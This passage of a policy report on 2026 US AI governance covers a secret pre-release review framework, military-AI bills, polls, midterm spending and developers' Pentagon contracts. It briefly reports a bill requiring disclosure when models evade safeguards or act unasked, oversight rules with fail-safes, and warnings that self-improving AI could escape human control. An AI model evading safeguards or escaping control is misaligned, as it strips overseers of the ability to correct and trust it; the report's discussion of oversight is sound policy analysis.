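People briefed on the document described parts of it to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. Open models are exempt. During the review, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. In September companies were still asking how to submit a model and who would review it. One person summarised the definition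 of a covered model as "you know what I mean", according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It later agreed with the government to narrow its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*; Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

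The withheld records include the seven-page framework and a draft of the June order, which the government identified as the document covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it drew these names from confidential customer lists that it received for national-security purposes. The list of withheld records is the best available evidence for Conner's argument, since it shows officials clearing particular customers well after the emergency in June.

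The government has a good reason to keep the partners' names secret, because a foreign spy agency could use them as a list of targets. Its reason for withholding the rules is weaker. It said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security" and invoked an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. In August, however, an official had defended keeping the framework private on the grounds that it was unclassified. Secrecy may also make the review less useful. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the process.

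### Trump's statements from September to November

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). The next day, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus contrasted Trump's loud opposition to regulating AI with the secret framework his officials were using.

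On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Trump's previous AI czar, Sacks, was a technology investor. Choosing an intelligence official to lead the task force suggests that Trump had come to see AI more as a security matter, although the task force does not by itself change any rule.

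Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

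These remarks are more consistent than they sound. Someone can dismiss human extinction as a fantasy and still worry that a model will help criminals hack a bank. The June order fits that view because it addresses hacking and does not mention loss of control. Trump could also object to binding rules while approving of informal requests, which let officials decide case by case whether to act. But developers can tell little from his remarks about which guardrails he would accept, and the condition about China could justify dropping any of them.

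### Two explanations for the change

One explanation is that officials changed their minds about the danger. The timing supports this, because the restrictions began within weeks of Mythos and concerned the abilities that made it alarming. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also support it, because hostility to Anthropic cannot explain them. OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon and was not in a public fight with the administration.

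However, the change concerned cyber risks rather than AI safety as a whole. In the action plan of July 2025, officials had already asked CAISI to test models for cyber risks. They learned from Mythos that the danger had arrived sooner, or was larger, than they had expected. Their views on loss of control did not change in a similar way, as Trump's "hoax" remark shows.

The other explanation is that officials objected all along to private companies setting the limits. This accounts for the apparent contradiction between February and June. Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the Pentagon did in February and fewer than the Commerce Department did in June, but both times officials insisted that the decision belonged to the government. This explanation also fits the role officials took in choosing trusted partners and the reported worry that outside demand for Mythos would interfere with government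 use.

The exemption for open models fits this explanation better than a general fear of dangerous models. Users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall it, so a government worried only about misuse would want to see it before release. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer decides who may use the model, so officials have no company's decision about access to overrule. A simpler possible explanation is that officials did not want to discourage American open models, which the action plan promoted as future global standards.

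The problem with this second explanation is its claim that the government was insisting on having the last word all along. In 2025 Vance, Sacks and the action plan objected mainly to limits set by governments, and the plan even left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The principle that the government must have the last word became prominent in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and it explains that dispute much better than it explains Vance's speech in Paris.

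The two explanations are most convincing together. Mythos gave officials a reason to intervene, and their views about who should decide helped determine how. If danger had been their only concern, they could have published a standard and applied it to every model of similar ability. A desire for control alone would not easily explain why they waited until 2026.

Personnel changes also matter, because most of the officials who imposed the limits were not the ones who had argued against them. Sacks left the White House shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. He reportedly still helped to delay the order in May, but he did not stop it, and in August he was publicly warning against a "DMV for AI" while his former colleagues were reviewing models. The cyber director's office, which had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and handled the records on trusted partners, lost its director, Cairncross,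 in November. Clayton and Miller, the new chief of staff, now have more say in whether the reviews continue.

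## Congress, public opinion and elections

Members of Congress began taking sides before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic passed. According to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected a settlement and said "there are other sources" if the company would not go along. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Most of the criticism that followed was about the supply chain risk designation, which went much further than a change of supplier.

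### Letters about the designation

Democrats wrote most of the letters from Congress. In a letter dated 27 February, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts told Hegseth that it was "incoherent and extreme" to threaten Anthropic with both the designation and the Defense Production Act (Office of Senator Markey, *Letter to DOD on AI Vendor Intimidation*, 2026). Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said the designation "makes Americans less safe" (Office of Senator Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

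On 23 March Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth about his negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and how far the military already used AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Two days later Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. They asked on what terms the Pentagon could use each company's technology, and what the company could do if the Pentagon misused it (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). These questions were useful because Anthropic's two exclusions never applied to any other supplier.

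The most bipartisan letter came from outside Congress. On 5 March, 35 former military officials, business leaders and advocates asked the leaders of both armed services committees to investigate the designation and the use of AI for surveillance and lethal weapons (Washington Technology, *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute*, 2026). The signatories described themselves as coming from "across parties and perspectives" in the letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation reproduced in *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026).

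Technology companies used the administration's own argument about competition. CCIA, their trade association, told the Pentagon that labelling an American company this way could undermine the government's "broader goals to ensure American leadership". This argument was more likely to persuade Republicans than one about surveillance. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* described the party as wanting to protect AI companies while its defence secretary was punishing one.

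### Bills on military AI

By mid-March some Democrats had gone from writing letters to drafting legislation. Adam Schiff of California was working on limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Others introduced bills over the next three months, and a Republican joined one of them in the autumn.

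| Bill and date | Sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act, 17 March | Elissa Slotkin (D) | Bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the US without an individual legal basis, and using lethal force without human oversight | Not enacted |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, 2 June | Kirsten Gillibrand (D) | Bar AI from targeting or launching nuclear weapons and from mass domestic surveillance; bar offensive fully autonomous weapons | Not enacted |
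| S. 4682, 4 June | Mark Kelly (D) | Require human judgment when autonomous weapons use force | Not enacted; a Senate committee used large parts of it |
| RAIDA Act, 8 June | Chris Coons (D), Jack Reed (D) | Require operators to be able to monitor and switch off AI systems; bar mass surveillance of people in the US | Not enacted; the main model for the committee's text |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, October | Jim Banks (R), Kirsten Gillibrand (D) | Make large AI contractors report security problems and worrying model behaviour | Not enacted |

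The Democratic sponsors did not concede that limits would weaken the military. Senator Slotkin of Michigan said in a statement from her office that "we must win the AI race against China", and that doing so required limits on the Pentagon's use of AI. Coons and Reed's proposal would make it official policy to use AI and autonomy to the fullest extent practicable, according to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). It would also sort systems into two tiers of risk and require more human oversight for the riskier tier. A tool that sorts spare parts would face fewer checks than one that picks targets, which partly answers the objection that safety rules slow everything down.

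Slotkin's surveillance rule would address the problem of purchased data better than a promise to obey existing law. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as requiring an individual legal basis for monitoring someone. An agency that wanted files on a million residents would need a legal basis for each of them, even if it had bought the data lawfully. Her rule on weapons is looser because the defence secretary could waive it in writing, though he could not delegate the decision. Classified annexes could also keep important details from the public. Gillibrand's ban covers only offensive weapons, so it would not apply to the missile defences that Michael had used as a counterexample.

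Some critics of military AI think the effect of such bills is overstated. Responsible Statecraft quoted one who called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. The critic is right that the bills would not prohibit it, but most of the sponsors were not trying to do so.

Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, describe the danger differently but agree on a remedy in their bill. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, and whether a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws or troubling behaviour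 within seven days of finding them to be material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their disclosures were still accurate.

Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks said the bill would help stop insider threats and keep America's advantage over adversaries who steal technology. They gave different reasons for the same reporting duties, which cover behaviour that a safety researcher would call a failure of alignment. But agreement was probably easier because the bill does not restrict the Pentagon's use of a model or a developer's right to sell one.

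### The annual defence bill

Members have a better chance of passing such limits through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, because Congress nearly always enacts it. Congress had already used the fiscal 2026 act to ask the Pentagon for a policy on systems that approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the policy must include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making" and prevent misuse.

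The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on 10 June 2026, when it finished its fiscal 2027 draft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted text largely following the bill by Coons and Reed. Slotkin had told NOTUS that she expected the committee's starting text to include her own proposals, which she said meant the two parties agreed on them (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

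The committee's text would write into law the main standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and say more about what that standard requires:

- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, with a fail-safe that returns it to manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions, and keep a database of failures and near misses.
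- AI may never make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also ban using the technology to "monitor, track, profile or target" people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

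The draft is weaker on weapons than Anthropic's exclusion, because the committee would allow fully autonomous weapons if commanders could supervise and stop them. But officials could not rewrite a statute on their own, as they can with the directive.

That difference had just become important because on 5 June, in the same memorandum that called for steerable and controllable AI, Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override any attempt to remove people from the decision to use force. But the law would still depend on good testing, and the administration had proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two thirds.

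The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Republicans hold a narrow majority of its 27 seats, so some Democrats must have supported it. Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, voted against the bill even though it contained his own provision. He objected to its cost and to Trump's conduct of the war with Iran. The vote is therefore a poor guide to what individual senators thought about AI.

The House put more weight on speed. Its draft included a framework for deploying models rapidly and an updated policy on autonomous systems, according to the House Armed Services Committee. It also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours more regulation, complained in a statement, *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, that the House had not strengthened human control of weapons.

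The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, MeriTalk reported. Six Democrats, including Jared Golden of Maine and Henry Cuellar of Texas, voted for it, and seven Republicans, including Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Chip Roy of Texas, voted against it. In the Senate, Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's bill a week earlier. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Iran and the level of spending.

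Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House committee, released a compromise between the two chambers in the second week of December. It authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). In the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and research contain no general rule on AI, only narrow provisions such as autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a trial of tools that protect AI systems' data. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's limits, because the House had put its own AI provisions in a later title, on cyberspace. Neither chamber had voted on the compromise when Rogers released it, and the Senate's limits remain a committee's proposal until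 it becomes law.

### What the public thinks

Coons said that "vast majorities" of Americans supported Anthropic's two exclusions, but polls support a weaker claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Hegseth could agree with that statement too, since the Pentagon's own directive requires human judgment. The dispute was about whether a supplier may refuse a use that the law allows, and a person can want human control of weapons without wanting Anthropic to enforce it.

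The evidence about the pace of AI is clearer. In a poll for The Economist from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 22% thought the pace was about right and 1% thought it was too slow.

| Group | Too quickly | About the right pace |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | 20% |
| Independents | 59% | 19% |
| Republicans | 66% | 28% |

Two thirds of Republicans therefore disagreed with the preference for speed that Vance and Hegseth had expressed. AP-NORC's October 2026 report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reached a similar overall result. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that opinions about the speed of AI leaned negative even among younger adults. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, just before the Pentagon's ultimatum, so their answers cannot be a reaction to the break with Anthropic.

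People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs rather than pathogens or loss of control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (30 March 2026), seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who fears losing an accounting job can want AI to slow down without having a view on safety frameworks.

Fox News came closest to asking about the race with China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred developing AI carefully "to manage potential risks to the U.S.", while two in ten preferred advancing rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China". Majorities in every group that Fox reported favoured caution. This is fairly strong evidence that mentioning China does not by itself persuade most voters to choose speed. However, the question did not mention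 the possible downsides of being careful, so the poll does not show how many people would still choose caution if it let China take the lead.

The Fox result also cannot show how much the framing affected people's answers, because both options appealed to American interests and every voter chose between the same two. Measuring that effect would take an experiment in which a pollster describes the same policy to everyone, such as mandatory testing of new models, but tells a random half that it prevents serious accidents and the other half that it protects the country from foreign adversaries. Any difference in support beyond what chance could produce would be due to the framing. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, a gap of less than about four points could easily be chance. None of the results above comes from such an experiment, so they don't show whether officials'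 appeals to national security have changed public support for safety rules.

### Campaign spending in 2026

Rival groups tried to influence the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the industry's committees aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them. Public First, the main opposing network, favours regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's non-profit arm. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported that super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections.

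The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal campaign records for The Intercept. About two fifths of that, $21.3 million, supported or opposed one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, got the result it wanted, but the money came from both sides and the race had other issues and candidates. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

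The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had recently reported $34 million in cash. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules.

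Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they had bet the most, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which opposes Leading the Future and so had every reason to emphasize the losses, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Republicans lost both chambers of Congress that day, so many of these candidates might have lost regardless of AI money. Comparing them with Republicans in similar districts who received none would be a fairer test, though it could still mislead because committees may send money to candidates who are already in trouble.

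Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed some Democratic victories partly to anger about data centres. Capital B, in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026), reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. These voters were rejecting part of what Vance had said would win the future of AI, but their reasons had little to do with whether AI models are safe. The results show that AI companies and investors could not reliably get their preferred candidates elected by spending money, but not that voters chose Democrats to get safety rules for AI or took Anthropic's side against the Pentagon.

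Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which gives the sponsors of the military AI bills a better chance of hearings and votes. The sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Trump could still veto the bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. New limits on the Pentagon would therefore need Republican votes or a place in a defence bill that Trump is willing to sign.

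## What developers did with their safety commitments

Congress has not yet written limits on military AI into law, so most existing limits come from developers' own contracts and policies. Several developers loosened those policies between 2024 and 2026. Officials were attacking AI safety for much of that period, but this does not show that their criticism caused the changes.

Developers began loosening their limits on military work before the second Trump administration, although the administration may have sped up the trend. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, when Biden was president, and Anthropic began supporting the military that June. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that gradually reversed bans on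 military work from 2024 to 2026.

### The agreements that other developers signed

Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard before the break with Anthropic. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement on 23 February and said officials insisted Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same terms. OpenAI signed on 27 February and Google two months later. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by 1 May eight companies had agreements to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

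| Developer | Permitted use | Publicly known limits | Control of the safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February | "All lawful use" | None | Not public |
| OpenAI, February, revised in March | "All lawful purposes" | Surveillance, autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google, April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
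| Anthropic, no agreement | Its usage policy | The two exclusions | Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything |

Google's terms are known only from anonymous sources. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report that the two sides agreed Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the reported terms, Google cannot veto how the government uses its AI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describing the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The word "appropriate" also appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so even binding terms might have added little to existing policy.

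xAI's decision is hard to attribute to the designation, which came later, and the Future of Life Institute describes xAI as already seeking defence work. The case is stronger for OpenAI. On 23 February a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal", and four days later they had one. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI signed because it thought the military needed strong models and because it wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and American AI developers. The second reason amounts to an admission that the government's fight with Anthropic influenced the decision. But the Pentagon also urgently needed a replacement for Claude because of that fight, which should have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position.

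### What OpenAI announced and what it signed

OpenAI announced three limits it called "red lines" and published some of the contract's wording alongside them. The first two cover the same subjects as Anthropic's exclusions.

| Announced limit | Wording published on 28 February | Revision of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing laws | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
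| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control | No change announced |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No change announced |

A contractual limit goes beyond the law if it forbids something the law allows. Suppose an autonomous weapon has passed every review in the Pentagon's directive and may lawfully choose its own targets. OpenAI's announced limit rules out using its models to direct this weapon, but the contract rules it out only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of this weapon, the clause does not apply to it.

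A contractual limit that restates the law still has some value, because if the Pentagon used the model illegally, it would also be breaking the contract. OpenAI says it could then end the agreement without waiting for a court or Congress to act. Such a limit does not help a company that thinks the law permits too much, as Anthropic does on surveillance.

OpenAI argues that its limits would outlast a change in the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording partly supports this. The testing requirement cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control gives no date. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contracts do not usually lock in current law, and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules at will. The disagreement gained practical importance in June, when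 Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must still meet the 2023 standard when it uses OpenAI's models, even if it relaxes the directive for everyone else.

The March revision on surveillance is stronger. OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the ban covers deliberate tracking through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Such purchases are often lawful, so on a natural reading this clause forbids something the law allows. For example, an analyst who bought the records of a million phones to find out who attended a protest would break the contract.

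The new clause forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who searched the same records for a foreign spy and kept what turned up about Americans might not violate it. It also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could cite to argue that lawful surveillance remains allowed. Even so, the Pentagon accepted a reference to purchased data three days after it cut off Anthropic, whose talks had stalled partly over that subject. This suggests that officials would accept some limits on lawful uses, at least in this wording and from this supplier.

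Pressure from customers and staff probably did more than the government to make OpenAI revise its Pentagon contract. On the Saturday after the deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Nearly 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter titled "we will not be divided". OpenAI revised the contract the following Monday and said it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible", but the backlash explains the timing much better.

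OpenAI says that, beyond the contract's wording, it relies on running the model only on cloud servers, keeping "full discretion" over the filters around it, and involving staff with security clearances in its use. If so, OpenAI can block a request as it happens, which Anthropic never could with Claude Gov. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon, but OpenAI, by its own description, has something closer to a veto than Anthropic had.

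OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio, but less so for a model in a data centre that picks targets for other systems to strike.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their current terms because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

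One of the documents contains a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether the document was a draft or the signed contract, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, so it wanted to change the model's behaviour as well as the contract's terms.

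### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

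This reasoning is close to the administration's, and Google published it two weeks after Trump took office. That was a week before Vance's Paris speech and eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use". Google may have been anticipating what the new government wanted, in which case the government influenced it without making a threat. Google also had a commercial reason, because its competitors were already moving into defence work. The evidence is not enough to separate these motives, but the timing rules out the possibility that Google gave way after officials punished another company.

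The pressure was more direct by April 2026, when Google signed its classified agreement. More than 560 employees had published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such a deal, and news of the signing came hours later (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Google could now argue, as it could not during the Maven protests, that refusing the Pentagon's language would carry "significant legal and business risks". The government's treatment of Anthropic made that argument believable, but the protest was also much smaller than in 2018, so Google might have signed even without it.

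Google still turned down some weapons work after dropping the pledge. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. But leaving a contest is much easier than refusing a contract term the Pentagon demands from everyone. Without a public pledge, employees and customers also have no standard to hold Google to the next time.

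### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the argument for the change was that a company that stopped alone would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk.

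Anthropic's argument applies the administration's reasoning about China to companies. Any developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, described a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to weaken their commitments. Anthropic's argument is therefore a stronger case for a rule that binds all developers than for having no rule.

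Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause training more simply than government pressure does, although the timing suggests pressure. Hegseth did not ask for that change, and it gained the company nothing in their dispute. Anthropic continued to refuse what he did ask for.

The government could still have contributed indirectly. A company can more easily keep a promise to pause alone if it expects the law to bind its competitors soon, and the administration had spent a year opposing such laws. This influence is plausible, but no public evidence shows that it affected Anthropic's decision. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less charitable, saying Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf had long thought the company's policy focused too much on future catastrophes and too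 little on the harm that chatbots already do.

### Whether the designation deterred others

The best evidence of deterrence concerns Anthropic's customers. Anthropic received at least a hundred worried inquiries, and one partner switched models for its federal work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated it as undisputed that defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it. Some investors were worried too. This evidence comes from the weeks before the preliminary injunction in March, when Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was still in force.

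Four technology trade associations described wider effects in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which they filed with the D.C. Circuit on 22 April. They said their members had spent weeks working out what officials' social media posts meant and whether they would have to rebuild products made with Claude's help. The associations also reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and predicted that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

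The prediction has not held up well for the largest companies. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the Pentagon announced its agreements with the eight suppliers. Smaller companies may have decided not to bid, which would be hard to detect. But the designation seems to have discouraged frontier developers from refusing the Pentagon's terms much more than from working for the Pentagon, which is probably what Hegseth wanted.

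In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers among those who understand it best. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. This satisfied part of a legal test, but it does not show how many people kept quiet.

Hundreds of employees spoke out by signing the two open letters after the designation was announced or in force, and OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. But OpenAI had just signed with the Pentagon, and employees who sign a letter with hundreds of colleagues run less risk than a company that refuses a contract alone. The designation is most likely to deter executives who would otherwise have asked for a limit, and a decision not to ask leaves no public record.

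### The opposite criticism

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety accused the company of too little caution in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

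The signatories want very different things. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, helped found a movement to speed AI up. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. They can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what it should do instead, so the number of signatories is little evidence of whether the company should slow down.

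The charge about regulation repeats Sacks's accusation and has the same problem, because the laws Anthropic supported put their heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic. The pledges were weakened, but "quietly" is a stretch, because the Center for AI Safety's newsletter discussed the change at the time. The charge about racing is the most serious. Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while competing at the frontier, and it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, one of the few that would have made it stop.

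Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher said the company was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its testing for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic is less careful than its competitors, but it does not address the charge about racing, because a company can have the best safeguards in an industry whose products are still too dangerous to build.

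The Pentagon objected to limits on how customers use a finished model, while the coalition objected mainly to how fast Anthropic builds new ones, so both criticisms could be correct, or neither. Criticism from both sides therefore does not show that the company has the balance about right.

### Which commitments survived

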